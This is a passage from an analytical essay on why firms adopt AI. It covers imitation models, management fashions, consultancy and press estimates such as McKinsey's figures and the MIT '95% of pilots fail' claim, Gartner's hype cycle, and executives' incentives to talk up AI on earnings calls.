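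In the simulations, 20 firms considered an innovation that would lose money on average. The outcome depended heavily on how much the firms' forecasts differed. When all the forecasts were close to the average loss, no firm wanted to adopt first. With somewhat more disagreement, a few optimists adopted and set off a bandwagon. With a great deal of disagreement, there were many optimists, but the bandwagon often stalled because the gap between one firm's threshold and the next was too wide.

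They then let firms learn, after a delay, how much earlier adopters had actually made or lost. With A for ambiguity, on a scale from 0 to 1, a firm's assessment became

own forecast + A × (number of adopters) + (1 − A) × (adopters' average profit),

where adopters with a better reputation count for more. Suppose ten firms of average reputation have adopted and have lost 1 unit each on average. If ambiguity is low, at 0.05, the adoptions add 0.5 to the assessment of a firm that has not yet adopted and the reported losses take away 0.95, so the news holds it back. At an ambiguity of 0.5 the adoptions add 5 and the losses take away only 0.5. Bandwagons therefore formed even though everyone had heard about the losses. How quickly the news arrived mattered only at middling levels of ambiguity, between about 0.1 and 0.6, where a longer delay let more firms adopt before the losses could stop them.

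This result follows largely from the equation. The pressure grows with every new adopter while the average loss stays about the same, and Rosenkopf and Abrahamson assumed from the start that ambiguity makes firms discount profit reports. They acknowledge that with far more than 20 firms, the pressure would have produced full adoption almost every time. The model shows how an industry could keep buying a technology after reports of losses, but not how often this happens. Firms in the model also can't reverse a decision to adopt, so it can't explain why companies drop a technology.

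### Copying the winners

Abandonment is central to adaptive emulation, a model that Strang and Macy (2001) built in *In search of excellence* to explain why business is so prone to fads. In the model, a firm that thinks it is failing copies its most successful peers. This can spread a worthless practice and then lead firms to abandon it, even though copying successful peers sounds like good management. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens.

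In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, each year's results are pure luck. Ten of the firms start out using an AI tool that does nothing. Each year, the 50 firms with the worst results copy the best performer, using the tool if that firm does and dropping it if not. The other 50 see no reason to change.

There is a 10% chance that one of the ten users comes first. If that happens, about half of the 90 non-users adopt the tool, which raises the number of users to about 55 that year. The business press now has a success story and what looks like a trend. With 55 users, the chance that next year's winner uses the tool is 55%, so the tool may well spread further. But in any year when a non-user comes first, half of the users drop it.

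Starting from ten users, the expected number next year is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10, so the copying rule gives a worthless tool no advantage on average. It does make the number of users swing widely by chance, and people notice and write about the upswings.

A useful tool can fail in the same way. If each of the ten users were twice as likely as each non-user to come first, a non-user would still come first 82% of the time, and any users that had done badly would drop a tool that was helping them. They would be wrongly judging the tool by a whole company's results, which depend on many other things.

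Copying the leading firm does less harm when the lead changes often. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) uses a simulation to show that closely matched competitors take turns leading, which exposes their imitators to a variety of practices. *Coevolution in management fashion* (Strang, David and Akhlaghpour) presents a related model that adds consultants who also copy their most successful peers, and in that model the fads persisted.

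These theories differ on what would change executives' minds about AI. If executives are in a cascade, one credible independent trial might be enough to make them reconsider their own evidence. If they are buying AI for legitimacy, such a trial would make little difference while the benefits remain hard to measure. Under adaptive emulation, struggling firms should be the quickest to copy, and a tool should fall out of favour when its best-known user has a bad year, even if the tool had nothing to do with it.

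### When copying makes sense

Imitation can still be sensible. In the cascade example, the third firm was right to follow the two buyers because the evidence as a whole favoured buying. It would have done worse by trusting only its own test. But this harms later firms, which lose the benefit of that test, and no single firm has much reason to prevent it.

Fear of falling behind can be reasonable too. Suppose a firm thinks an AI tool has only a 30% chance of working. If it does work, starting a year after competitors will cost the firm $2 million, and a $200,000 pilot now would avoid the delay. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, so the firm should run the pilot even though the tool will probably disappoint. Competitors' actual or potential gains are a good reason to spend the $200,000, but they don't make the tool more likely to work, and it would be a mistake to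 cut staff as though it already had.

How well copying works also depends on what the firm copies and from whom. Posen and colleagues (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, identified conditions under which copying common practices tends to spread bad ones. In the simulations in *How Much to Copy*, the benefit of copying depended on how similar the two firms were and how much one practice relied on others. The car insurer with 60 claims clerks might copy a rival's AI system but lack the modern claims database that made it useful to the rival. A widely copied technology may still be a good one. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside others that spread inefficient ones.

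### Do firms copy one another's AI investment?

Firms that respond separately to the same events can look as if they are copying one another. If a vendor releases a much better model in March and half the banks in a country buy it by June, they may have copied one another, or they may all have read the same test results. A tax break or a staff shortage could also lead them all to buy at once. Most of the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed invested in AI in 2025, and more expected to in 2026, but AI improved rapidly over that period, so the increase doesn't prove that firms copied one another. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) point out that this problem has made it hard to measure how much firms influence one another.

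An experiment can separate copying from a shared response to the same events by telling some firms, chosen at random, what their peers are doing. The other firms see the same new models, tax rules and news, so a difference in plans between the two groups must come from the information about peers. In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran such an experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries, using a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. A senior executive at each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025. The researchers then told half of the firms the actual share in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined, as measured in an earlier round of the survey.

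The average guess for the firm's own country was about 16%, 14 percentage points too low. Firms that heard the true figures planned to devote 10.1% of their total investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% in the other group. The researchers estimate that for each additional percentage point of domestic peers a firm expects to invest in AI, it raises AI's share of its planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about firms in the three large economies had no clear effect.

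The message did not mention whether anyone's investment had paid off, so these executives were responding to how common AI was, not to its success. A firm that "had invested" may also use AI very little. In the same survey, 70% of firms used AI in some way, but only 9% used it significantly. The increase in planned spending came mostly from larger planned amounts, as the researchers could not detect an effect on whether a firm planned to invest at all. Executives stated these plans moments after hearing the figures, and some of the plans may never turn into spending.

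The executives underestimated how many of their competitors were investing in AI, whereas one might expect them to overestimate it if they had caught AI fever from those competitors. Their mistaken beliefs were therefore probably holding AI investment down. However, more than half of the firms had fewer than 15 workers, and the boards of large listed companies may hear much more about one another's AI projects. Baumann and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage investment by telling firms how many of their peers have adopted AI. This would increase investment whether or not it was worthwhile, which is a good reason to publish the results of adoption along with the rates.

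Cullen and colleagues had run a similar experiment earlier in 2025 with about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey, and found less imitation in AI. Firms underestimated their competitors' use of advanced technologies by almost 25 percentage points. Hearing the true figures raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that many firms already planned to use AI, and that firms may be more cautious about following peers into something new and experimental. Harvard Business School's AI Institute expects similar responses for AI as the technology matures.

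If that explanation is right, it counts against the bandwagon model, in which firms copy more when an innovation's value is harder to judge. Robots have a long record in factories, yet firms responded more clearly to news about robots than to news about AI. But both effects are too uncertain to settle the question, and the euro-area experiment did find a response for AI a few months later. It measured AI's share of investment rather than adoption, which may have made smaller changes visible.

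Whether firms follow peers to keep up with them or to learn from them is also unsettled. A firm with few competitors can still learn from others but has less reason to fear them, so if fear of falling behind drives copying, peers should have more influence in markets where many firms compete. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern. The effect of beliefs about domestic peers was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, though the first figure is unreliable. In Italy the effect was larger in more concentrated markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Menkhoff's German experiment suggests that both motives are present. When firms that already used AI learned how many competitors did too, they cut their prices, as they would if they expected tougher competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business,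 which looks more like learning than fear.

There is less direct evidence of fear. The interview study *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) reported that fear of missing out influenced AI adoption, but it also reported peer pressure against automation. Interviews can show that such feelings exist, but not how common they are or how much they affect spending. None of these studies fully tests the theories. In a cascade, firms set aside their own evidence about a tool, and the two peer experiments did not measure whether this happened. A test of adaptive emulation would have to tell firms which of their peers had done well, and the experiments did not do that.

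In early 2026 Microsoft offered AI coding agents to tens of thousands of its engineers, and the researchers Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva tracked who used them. LeadDev reports that an engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues in the wider group under the same senior manager already used it. An engineer who would otherwise have had a 20% chance of trying it would then have about a 44% chance. Some of this may reflect shared needs rather than copying, because colleagues in the same part of a company often do similar work. Whether engineers kept using the tool depended on how well it fitted their work. If firms behave in the same way, a competitor's decision to renew its licences after a year is much better evidence that a tool is useful than its decision to buy them.

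## How consultancies, analysts and the business press shape belief

Firms that copy a competitor's AI project often first hear about it from a consultancy or a business magazine. These organisations also name new techniques, explain why companies need them, and choose which companies to hold up as examples. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) proposes a theory of how they do this. It defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress, spread by fashion setters (consultancies, management gurus, business media and business schools). The definition excludes techniques that lose popularity because the problem they solved has gone away.

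### Why managers want new techniques

According to the theory, shareholders, directors and staff expect managers to be rational, which means pursuing important goals by the most efficient means, and they expect management to keep improving. But in many parts of a business nobody knows which means are most efficient, so managers show they are rational by using techniques that other people believe to be rational. No technique can serve this purpose for long, because a company that has used the same one for fifteen years doesn't seem to be making progress. So there is always demand for techniques that look both sensible and new.

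Suppose the directors of the car insurer with 60 claims clerks ask the chief executive what the company is doing about the cost of claims. "We are introducing AI agents" will probably satisfy them better than "we are training the clerks", even if the training would save more.

In 1991 Abrahamson explained the demand for management fashions by managers' collective tastes, but by 1996 he thought this explanation was incomplete. Managers may want to look original without looking odd, or they may try any promised cure when results disappoint them. Well-regarded firms may drop a technique once less-regarded firms take it up. But managers also look for new techniques because competition or technology has opened a real gap between their firm's performance and what they want it to be. A purchase alone therefore doesn't show whether the firm was following a fashion.

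### How fashion setters supply them

Abrahamson divided the supply of management fashions into four stages. First, someone creates a technique. This is often a manager solving a problem at work, but consultants also invent techniques or rediscover forgotten ones. Fashion setters then select a few of the many available techniques, work out an argument for each, and spread those arguments through books, magazines, conferences and sales visits.

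The argument has to persuade managers that they face an urgent problem and that this technique is the most efficient way to solve it. Some arguments rest on solid research. Abrahamson gave the example of job enrichment, the practice of giving employees more varied and responsible work. Other arguments rest on a few successful companies that use the technique, with a promise that everyone else can have the same success.

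Fashion setters compete to be first to sense what managers are beginning to want, put it into words, and spread it. Managers' responses then influence what fashion setters promote next. Abrahamson compared this to car design in the 1980s, when good sales of rounded cars encouraged designers to make the next year's models even rounder. A consultancy or business school that arrives late looks behind the times, so it has a reason to publish before the evidence is complete.

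The theory is more detailed than the evidence for it. Abrahamson wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how fashion setters select techniques. He cited research that found hospitals were more likely to adopt matrix management, where staff answer to two bosses, when the press wrote more about it. But journalists also write about what hospitals are already doing, so adoption could also have increased the coverage.

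### Quality circles

Abrahamson's main example was quality circles, the employee groups that spread through American firms in the 1980s. In a New York Stock Exchange survey, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982. Edward Lawler and Susan Mohrman estimated that 90% of the Fortune 500 adopted them in the same period. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had abandoned them by 1987.

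Together these figures imply that about 450 of the 500 companies adopted quality circles and that fewer than 90 still had them in 1987. This calculation is rough because it combines one team's estimate with another team's survey. It also counts a company that tried two circles in one factory the same as one that set them up everywhere.

The number of articles about quality circles rose quickly in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983, and was back to its earlier level by 1986. Abrahamson also measured the proceedings of the quality circle association's annual meetings, and their thickness rose and fell in much the same way. Press attention was still high in 1983, when most large companies had already adopted the technique. An executive who took this coverage as a sign that quality circles had a long future would have been wrong.

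Companies that dropped quality circles may still have learned something from them. Abrahamson saw the circles as a forerunner of total quality management, a broader effort to improve quality throughout a company. If a firm closed its circles but kept asking workers about defects, the survey would record only the closure.

In a later article, also called *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) studied writing about quality circles as the fashion rose and declined. The writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned during the rise, and calmer and more qualified during the decline. They saw this as superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they are learning what works but have misjudged what caused the results. For example, American writers saw that Japanese companies used quality circles and that Japanese industry was thriving, and concluded that quality circles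 would make American industry thrive too.

This pattern is unhelpful to executives because the careful analysis comes after most of them have spent the money. It may come late partly because there is more to analyse by then.

### Organizing visions

Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller developed a related idea for information technology in *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (1997). Vendors, consultants, journalists and users together develop what the paper calls an organizing vision, an idea of how organisations can use a technology and why they should. Executives who have never seen the technology at work can use this vision to understand what it is for and to justify the investment to others. The vision also attracts the vendors, skilled staff and money that a project needs.

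The term "AI agent" is a current example. A model that writes text and operates other software could be useful to an insurer in dozens of ways. Once people describe it as an agent that handles claims, managers can see which department it belongs to, whose budget will pay for it and whose work it might do. But the description may greatly overstate what the system can reliably do.

An exaggerated vision can partly come true. If enough companies believe in claims agents, software firms will write the connections to old claims databases and colleges will teach people to supervise the agents, and both will make the next project easier. But a vision can't make up for a system that gets claims wrong. Expert systems had their own organizing vision, which research firms such as Butler Cox in Britain helped to spread.

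### Consultants who copy one another

Consultants may help create a fashion without knowing it. In the simulation by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, consultants were as unsure as their clients, so they copied one another. Fads appeared reliably when firms' results depended strongly on which consultant they had chosen.

An invented example shows how such a fad can end. Five good consultancies install AI systems for claims handling, and 80% of their projects succeed. Fifteen weaker consultancies notice the money and offer the same service, but only 40% of their projects succeed. If all twenty handle the same number of projects, the overall success rate is

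(5 × 80% + 15 × 40%) / 20 = 50%.

Clients see the success rate fall from 80% to 50% and conclude that the technology was oversold, although the good consultancies succeed as often as before. They now face fifteen new competitors, so they move to a less crowded service. Their early successes there attract attention, and the cycle starts again.

Real clients can sometimes tell a good consultancy from a weak one. But the model suggests that executives who hear that AI projects are disappointing should find out who carried them out.

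### McKinsey's trillions

In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published *The economic potential of generative AI*, which became one of the best-known optimistic estimates of the technology's value. Its researchers listed 63 uses of generative AI in 16 business functions, each with a measurable result in new revenue or lower costs. They estimated that these uses would be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year if companies applied them across the world economy. *Economic Forecast — GenAI Boom*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put this at roughly 2 to 4% of world output.

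An estimate of this kind is an estimate of potential, which can differ greatly from what companies will gain. Suppose 100 insurers could each save $1 million a year by using AI to write claim assessments. The potential is $100 million a year. Five years later 40 of them use it, each saves $600,000 because some claims turn out to be unsuitable, and each spends $300,000 a year running the system. The net gain is

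40 × ($600,000 − $300,000) = $12 million.

Competition may then force the insurers to lower their premiums, which would pass much of the $12 million on to customers. So the original $100 million figure could be accurate and still be a poor guide to anyone's profits.

Gordon and Murray (2023) reported the estimate in Fortune on the day it was published and repeated McKinsey's comparison to the size of the British economy. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarised it the same day in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023). Both kept McKinsey's wording that generative AI "could" add this much.

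Later versions were less careful. McKinsey's own promotional article changed "could" to "can" and promised that the technology would give workers "superpowers". By August, an article on the website Voicebot was headlined *Generative AI Will Add Trillions to Global Economy* (2023). In October, Consultancy.eu's *Generative AI can add up to $4.4 trillion in productivity annually* (2023) added "in the coming years", although McKinsey had given no date for the value of the 63 uses. McKinsey's scenarios for how fast AI would spread, in a separate part of the study, ran to between 2040 and 2060.

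A figure like this can persuade directors, perhaps rightly, that AI is too important to ignore. But they can't use it to set a budget, because a world total doesn't show how the gains divide between companies, or between companies and their customers. A director of a company with $1 billion in revenue can't assume that AI will bring in 2 to 4% of that, or $20 million to $40 million a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of work in the United States, and that about 23% of this would be worth handing over within ten years. He put the average cost saving on that work at 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives

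0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%,

which was his upper estimate of how much AI would raise productivity over the whole decade. McKinsey had estimated the value of using AI everywhere, while Acemoglu estimated what the economy would realise by a certain date, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu's is also sensitive to its inputs. If AI can do twice as much of the work as he assumed, the answer doubles, and AI systems have improved enormously since he wrote.

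### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The paper appeared in the summer of 2025 under the name of Project NANDA, an MIT group that was developing ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

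The 95% seems to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI tool.

| Stage | General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Five per cent of organisations succeeded with a task-specific tool, but 80% had never piloted one, so most of the 95% described as failures had not tried. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general-purpose tools, four pilots in five led to successful use.

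Success also had several meanings. In the chart, it meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it meant use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. In the summary, the successful 5% were pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool that saves a company $50,000 a year would meet some of these definitions and not others, but its return would not be zero.

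The paper also reports that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the chart. Together they imply an overall deployment rate of at least 33%, so a success rate of 25% is possible only if many deployed tools did not count as successes.

The sample was also small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, only about ten organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, and two or three had succeeded. With three successes out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Azhar and Petrovic (2026), in *How 95% escaped into the world*, suggested a narrower range of 10 to 40%, based on asking several AI models. Without the underlying data, they also guessed that the share of pilots without measurable results was probably in the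 low 80s.

Challapally and colleagues also measured returns only six months after the pilot, although they found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. They acknowledged in the appendix that the six-month window might understate success. Azhar and Petrovic add that someone interviewed in January might have been describing a project three months old, and someone interviewed in June a project that had run for more than a year.

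Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times and could not find where the 95% figure came from. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he called on the project to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, also pointed to the researchers' interests. The researchers blamed most failures on tools that could not remember or learn, named NANDA's own technology among the systems that would help solve the problem, and warned companies that the time to act was running out. In 1996, Abrahamson had described this kind of argument, in which a fashion setter alarms managers about a performance gap and then offers the means to close it.

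Raynovich has an interest of his own, because his firm sells research on companies' successes with AI. He argued that 95% of companies could not be failing with AI, because his firm had collected more than 130 cases with clear benefits. But 130 successes would be consistent with a 95% failure rate if 2,600 companies had tried AI.

Even the corrected success rate of 25% would mean that three in four task-specific pilots fell short. The pilots used AI systems from 2024 and early 2025, so the rate may be quite different now.

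### How the number travelled

On 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported the MIT study's findings in Fortune's newsletter for chief financial officers. The article described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a stricter test than any in the study, and put the number of interviews at 150 instead of 52. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) described how investors had treated the study as a judgment on AI as a whole, although its findings were narrower.

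MIT's name gave the number much of its authority. Azhar and Petrovic found that the document was on MIT's website for only about a month. When they asked about it, the director of the MIT Media Lab called it "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece", and in December a spokesperson confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part in unpublished work. Copies with the MIT logo continued to circulate.

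MIT had acted more firmly over an optimistic claim a few months earlier. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, it announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a student's paper on AI and scientific discovery. Although no journal had published the paper, MIT made its concerns public because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effects. MIT had reviewed the student's paper and doubted that its data were real, whereas the main complaint about the NANDA study is that its data do not support its headline.

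The episode also complicates what Abrahamson and Fairchild found for quality circles. Enthusiasm for AI was already high when the pessimistic claim appeared, but the claim spread as a dramatic headline, and the calm analysis came from people who doubted the claim. Executives can't assume that bad news about a technology is more carefully argued than good news.

### Why failure sells as well as success

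Consultancies and vendors found the 95% figure useful. Lyzr (2025), which sells AI agents, repeated it in its sales material and blamed the failures on poor execution. The IT services firm Hitachi Solutions called the headline misleading in *Why most AI pilots flop*, then advised readers on how to be among the few that succeed. Firms that sell help with AI benefit when companies believe that the potential gains are large and that most companies will fail to achieve them on their own.

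The consultancy BCG makes a similar case in *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value*. It found that only a minority of the more than 500 companies it studied were turning their ambitions for generative AI into measurable value. It also found that one group of companies had realised more than 2.5 times as much value as the others. But BCG had chosen that group partly because its companies had captured at least 75% of the value they expected. Companies chosen this way will usually show more value than the rest, whatever they did differently.

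Vendors' surveys can produce the opposite result. In Google's *The ROI of generative AI*, 74% of organisations reported already seeing a return. Google sells AI services, and respondents could report a return without showing that it was large or had reached the company's accounts. Most of the gap between 74% and 5% probably comes from differences in definitions and in the choice of respondents.

Consultancies earn a lot of money from AI work, which gives them a reason to keep clients interested in it. A firm that hopes to be hired again also has a reason not to promise too much. Accenture reported about $2.7 billion in revenue from generative AI and related work in its financial year to August 2025, about 4% of its total, and $5.9 billion in newly signed contracts. BCG attributed about a fifth of its $13.5 billion revenue in 2024 to AI. Each firm decides for itself what counts as AI work,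 so the percentages aren't comparable.

Sources that seem separate may also share an interest or a data set. MIT Sloan Management Review, a business school's magazine, produces its annual report on AI and business strategy with BCG, a consultancy. An executive who hears the same conclusion from a consultant, a magazine and a professor may be hearing the results of a single survey.

The influence of these sources on purchases is less clear. Challapally and colleagues asked how leaders had discovered AI products. Existing vendors accounted for 20%, referrals from partners for 15%, informal recommendations from peers for 13%, and industry publications or webinars for only 6%. These figures have the same weaknesses as the rest of the study. They also cover only how leaders found particular products, and an executive may well decide to look for an AI tool after reading a magazine, then get one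 from a vendor.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Many executives got the idea that technologies are first overrated and then underrated from a Gartner chart called the hype cycle, which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. The curve begins with a breakthrough, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more gently to a plateau, where companies use the technology productively. Gartner's analysts publish charts every year showing where they think each technology stands.

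The curve describes a real pattern. Expectations often outrun results for a time, because enthusiasm can grow in weeks while companies need months or years to reorganise their work. A board can also use the chart as a reminder that disappointing early projects don't prove a technology is useless.

Gartner's hype cycle is much weaker as a forecast. Some technologies never reach the plateau, although the curve shows all of them heading for it. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's past charts of emerging technologies. About a quarter of the more than 200 technologies had appeared in only one year, and only a handful had moved along the curve roughly as expected. Some that vanished may have continued under another name, since Gartner changes its labels and its selection from year to year.

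*Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) studied 579 management techniques to find out why some last and others disappear. Company churches, for example, quickly went out of fashion, while employee holidays, which some firms introduced in the same era, became so ordinary that hardly anyone thinks of them as a management technique.

An executive who believes that AI is in the trough of Gartner's hype cycle still has to find out whether and when it will recover. A technology's position on the curve reflects what people expect of it, not what it can do. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, but AI systems became much more capable over those two years. A company that took the trough as a sign that the technology had stalled would have been wrong.

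### What pooled experience can add

Consultancies and research firms have experience across many companies, which their clients lack. An insurer may replace its claims system once in fifteen years, while a large consultancy may have worked on forty such projects. The consultancy's staff will know how often old databases cause delays, which savings tend to disappear, and how long clerks take to trust a new system. Competitors seldom share this information with one another, especially when a project has gone badly.

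If ten of the consultancy's forty AI projects were still in use and saving money after two years, the success rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. An insurer whose only pilot failed could learn a lot from this, because one failure is compatible with almost any success rate.

The benefit depends on the consultancy counting all forty projects, because a report on only the ten successes would have the same weakness as a vendor's chosen demonstration. An executive deciding whether to hire the consultancy is in a good position to ask how many projects it started, how many the clients still use, and whether a client that gave up would talk.

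## How investors, boards and pay affect what executives say

Consultancies and their clients both have reasons to sound confident about AI. When a chief executive speaks in public, the audience includes investors who could sell their shares, directors who could replace the chief executive, staff who could leave and customers who could decide not to buy. Any of them may reward confidence. BCG (2026) found that half of the 640 chief executives it surveyed thought their job stability depended on getting AI strategy right by 2026. An executive in that position might privately doubt AI and have good reasons not to say so.

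Suppose half of all chief executives privately believe that AI will pay off at their firms, and 95% of these believers say so in public. If 80% of the doubters say the same, the probability that a confident speaker is a believer is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

Listeners learn almost nothing from the confident statement, but they learn more from an admission of doubt. Only 5% of believers and 20% of doubters admit doubt, so an executive who does is 80% likely to be a doubter.

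### What popular techniques did for companies and their chief executives

Sounding up to date about a management technique can bring large rewards even when the technique does little for profits. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the first half of the 1990s. They chose three techniques the press often wrote about: quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment, which gives workers more say in decisions.

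They used newspaper and magazine articles to measure a company's association with these techniques in two ways. One was the number of articles that mentioned both the company and a technique, adjusted for the company's size. The other was the share of the company's press coverage that mentioned the techniques, which is harder to raise through publicity alone. To find out which companies had really changed how they worked, they used an earlier study in which a former examiner for a national quality award had interviewed managers. On that evidence, 36 of the 100 companies had seriously put total quality management into practice.

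| Outcome | Press coverage linking the company to the techniques | Total quality management in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reputation | Higher | Higher |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus | Higher | Higher over four years, unclear in a single year |
| Chief executive's long-term pay | No effect | No effect |

Performance was an average of returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies whose coverage concentrated on the techniques performed slightly worse the following year, but there was no clear effect over three to five years.

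The reputation scores came from Fortune's survey of executives, directors and financial analysts, who rated companies in industries they knew. Between 1991 and 1995, companies that practised total quality management gained about 0.35 points more than the others, after allowing for size and profits. This was a noticeable but modest gain, given an average score of 6.67. Raters also thought companies linked to the techniques were more innovative and better managed, but did not rate them higher on financial soundness or use of assets, which are easier to check. Press coverage improved a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether the company had a real quality programme.

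Boards seem to have responded in a similar way. Chief executives of companies linked to the techniques received higher salaries and bonuses, and their companies' financial performance had little or no detectable effect on that pay. Long-term pay, such as share options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest this is because long-term pay usually depends on meeting performance goals, while salary reflects how much the board trusts the chief executive.

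The study can't show that executives adopted the techniques to earn more. An energetic chief executive might attract press coverage, introduce teams and negotiate a good salary without one causing the others. The techniques may also have reduced defects in particular factories without a visible effect on company-wide profits. Still, chief executives who followed the fashion could earn more without raising profits.

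### AI on earnings calls

Every quarter, executives of listed companies present results to investors and analysts on an earnings call. According to Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray*, the data company FactSet found that AI came up in a record 331 of these calls between September and December 2025, six times the level before ChatGPT.

When executives link AI to productivity, they mostly talk about future gains, which nobody can check at the time. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 calls by American companies from 2000 to 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity.

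Companies' filings to regulators show a similar pattern. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) analysed filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, using a language model and a human check of 1,000 passages. Passages about AI were 6.3 times as frequent per filing in 2023–2025 as in 2017–2022, but passages describing AI in current use were only 3.3 times as frequent. The share of AI passages that described current use therefore fell from about 26% to about 13.5%.

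Companies reported more real use of AI, along with much more general discussion of it. That discussion may not be boasting, because filings have to describe risks. For example, a warning that AI might help hackers counts as discussing AI without reporting its use.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared earnings calls with employees' online CVs at 721 American companies outside the technology sector, between 2016 and mid-2024, to find out whether companies act on what they say about AI. AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's investment in AI. Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI specialists, but mainly because large, well-funded companies did more of both. When a company started to talk more about AI, it did not hire more AI specialists over the next two years, although before 2019 such talk had been followed by hiring.

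In 246 cases up to mid-2022, a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI specialists for two years. Some of these companies may have followed through in ways that CVs don't show, such as training existing staff. Li tried to limit this problem by counting only talk about AI work inside the company, so that a firm that bought a vendor's tool would not be counted as failing to follow through.

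The stock market gives executives a reason to talk about AI. In a later summary, Li reports that a large increase in AI talk (one standard deviation) raised the share price by about 0.2% over three days, but within a year this had become a loss of 1.9%. An equally large increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but was followed by a gain of 9.3% over twelve months.

For a chief executive with $50 million in shares, a 0.2% rise in the share price is worth $100,000 and a 1.9% fall costs $950,000. Talking about AI is therefore profitable only for someone who can sell soon. Companies about to issue new shares are in that position, and Li found that they talked much more about AI on calls in the week before an offering, without hiring more AI staff. Chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price also increased their AI talk more than others after ChatGPT appeared, again without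 a clear increase in hiring.

The later fall in the share price is less certain than the early rise. In the 2025 version of the study, AI talk in general was still associated with higher returns a year later, and only companies that talked without hiring did worse. That version counted statements about current AI work, while the later one counted plans, which may explain the difference. But *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) also found a rise followed by a reversal after six to twelve months among Chinese listed companies. Long-term investors there tended to sell when a company claimed more than it did, while short-term investors bought in response to the talk.

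Simple comparisons of share prices are much less informative. AllMind's *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade* reports that shares in companies citing AI had risen 13.9% in 2025 by early December, against 5.7% for the rest. But 95% of calls in information technology and communication services mentioned AI, so the gap may reflect a good year for technology shares and be weak evidence of how investors respond to the word "AI".

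Companies' spending matches what they say about AI better than their hiring does, at least for the biggest companies. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster in 2025 at companies that spoke positively about AI than at other companies. The largest companies accounted for 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to total investment growth, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many smaller companies that praised AI did not invest much more, though they may have been renting computing power from the large ones, which doesn't count as capital spending.

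### False claims about AI

Exaggeration becomes a legal matter when it misleads investors. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Presto Automation. The SEC (2025) found that the company had made false and misleading statements, in its filings and in public, about Presto Voice, its product for taking orders at drive-through restaurants.

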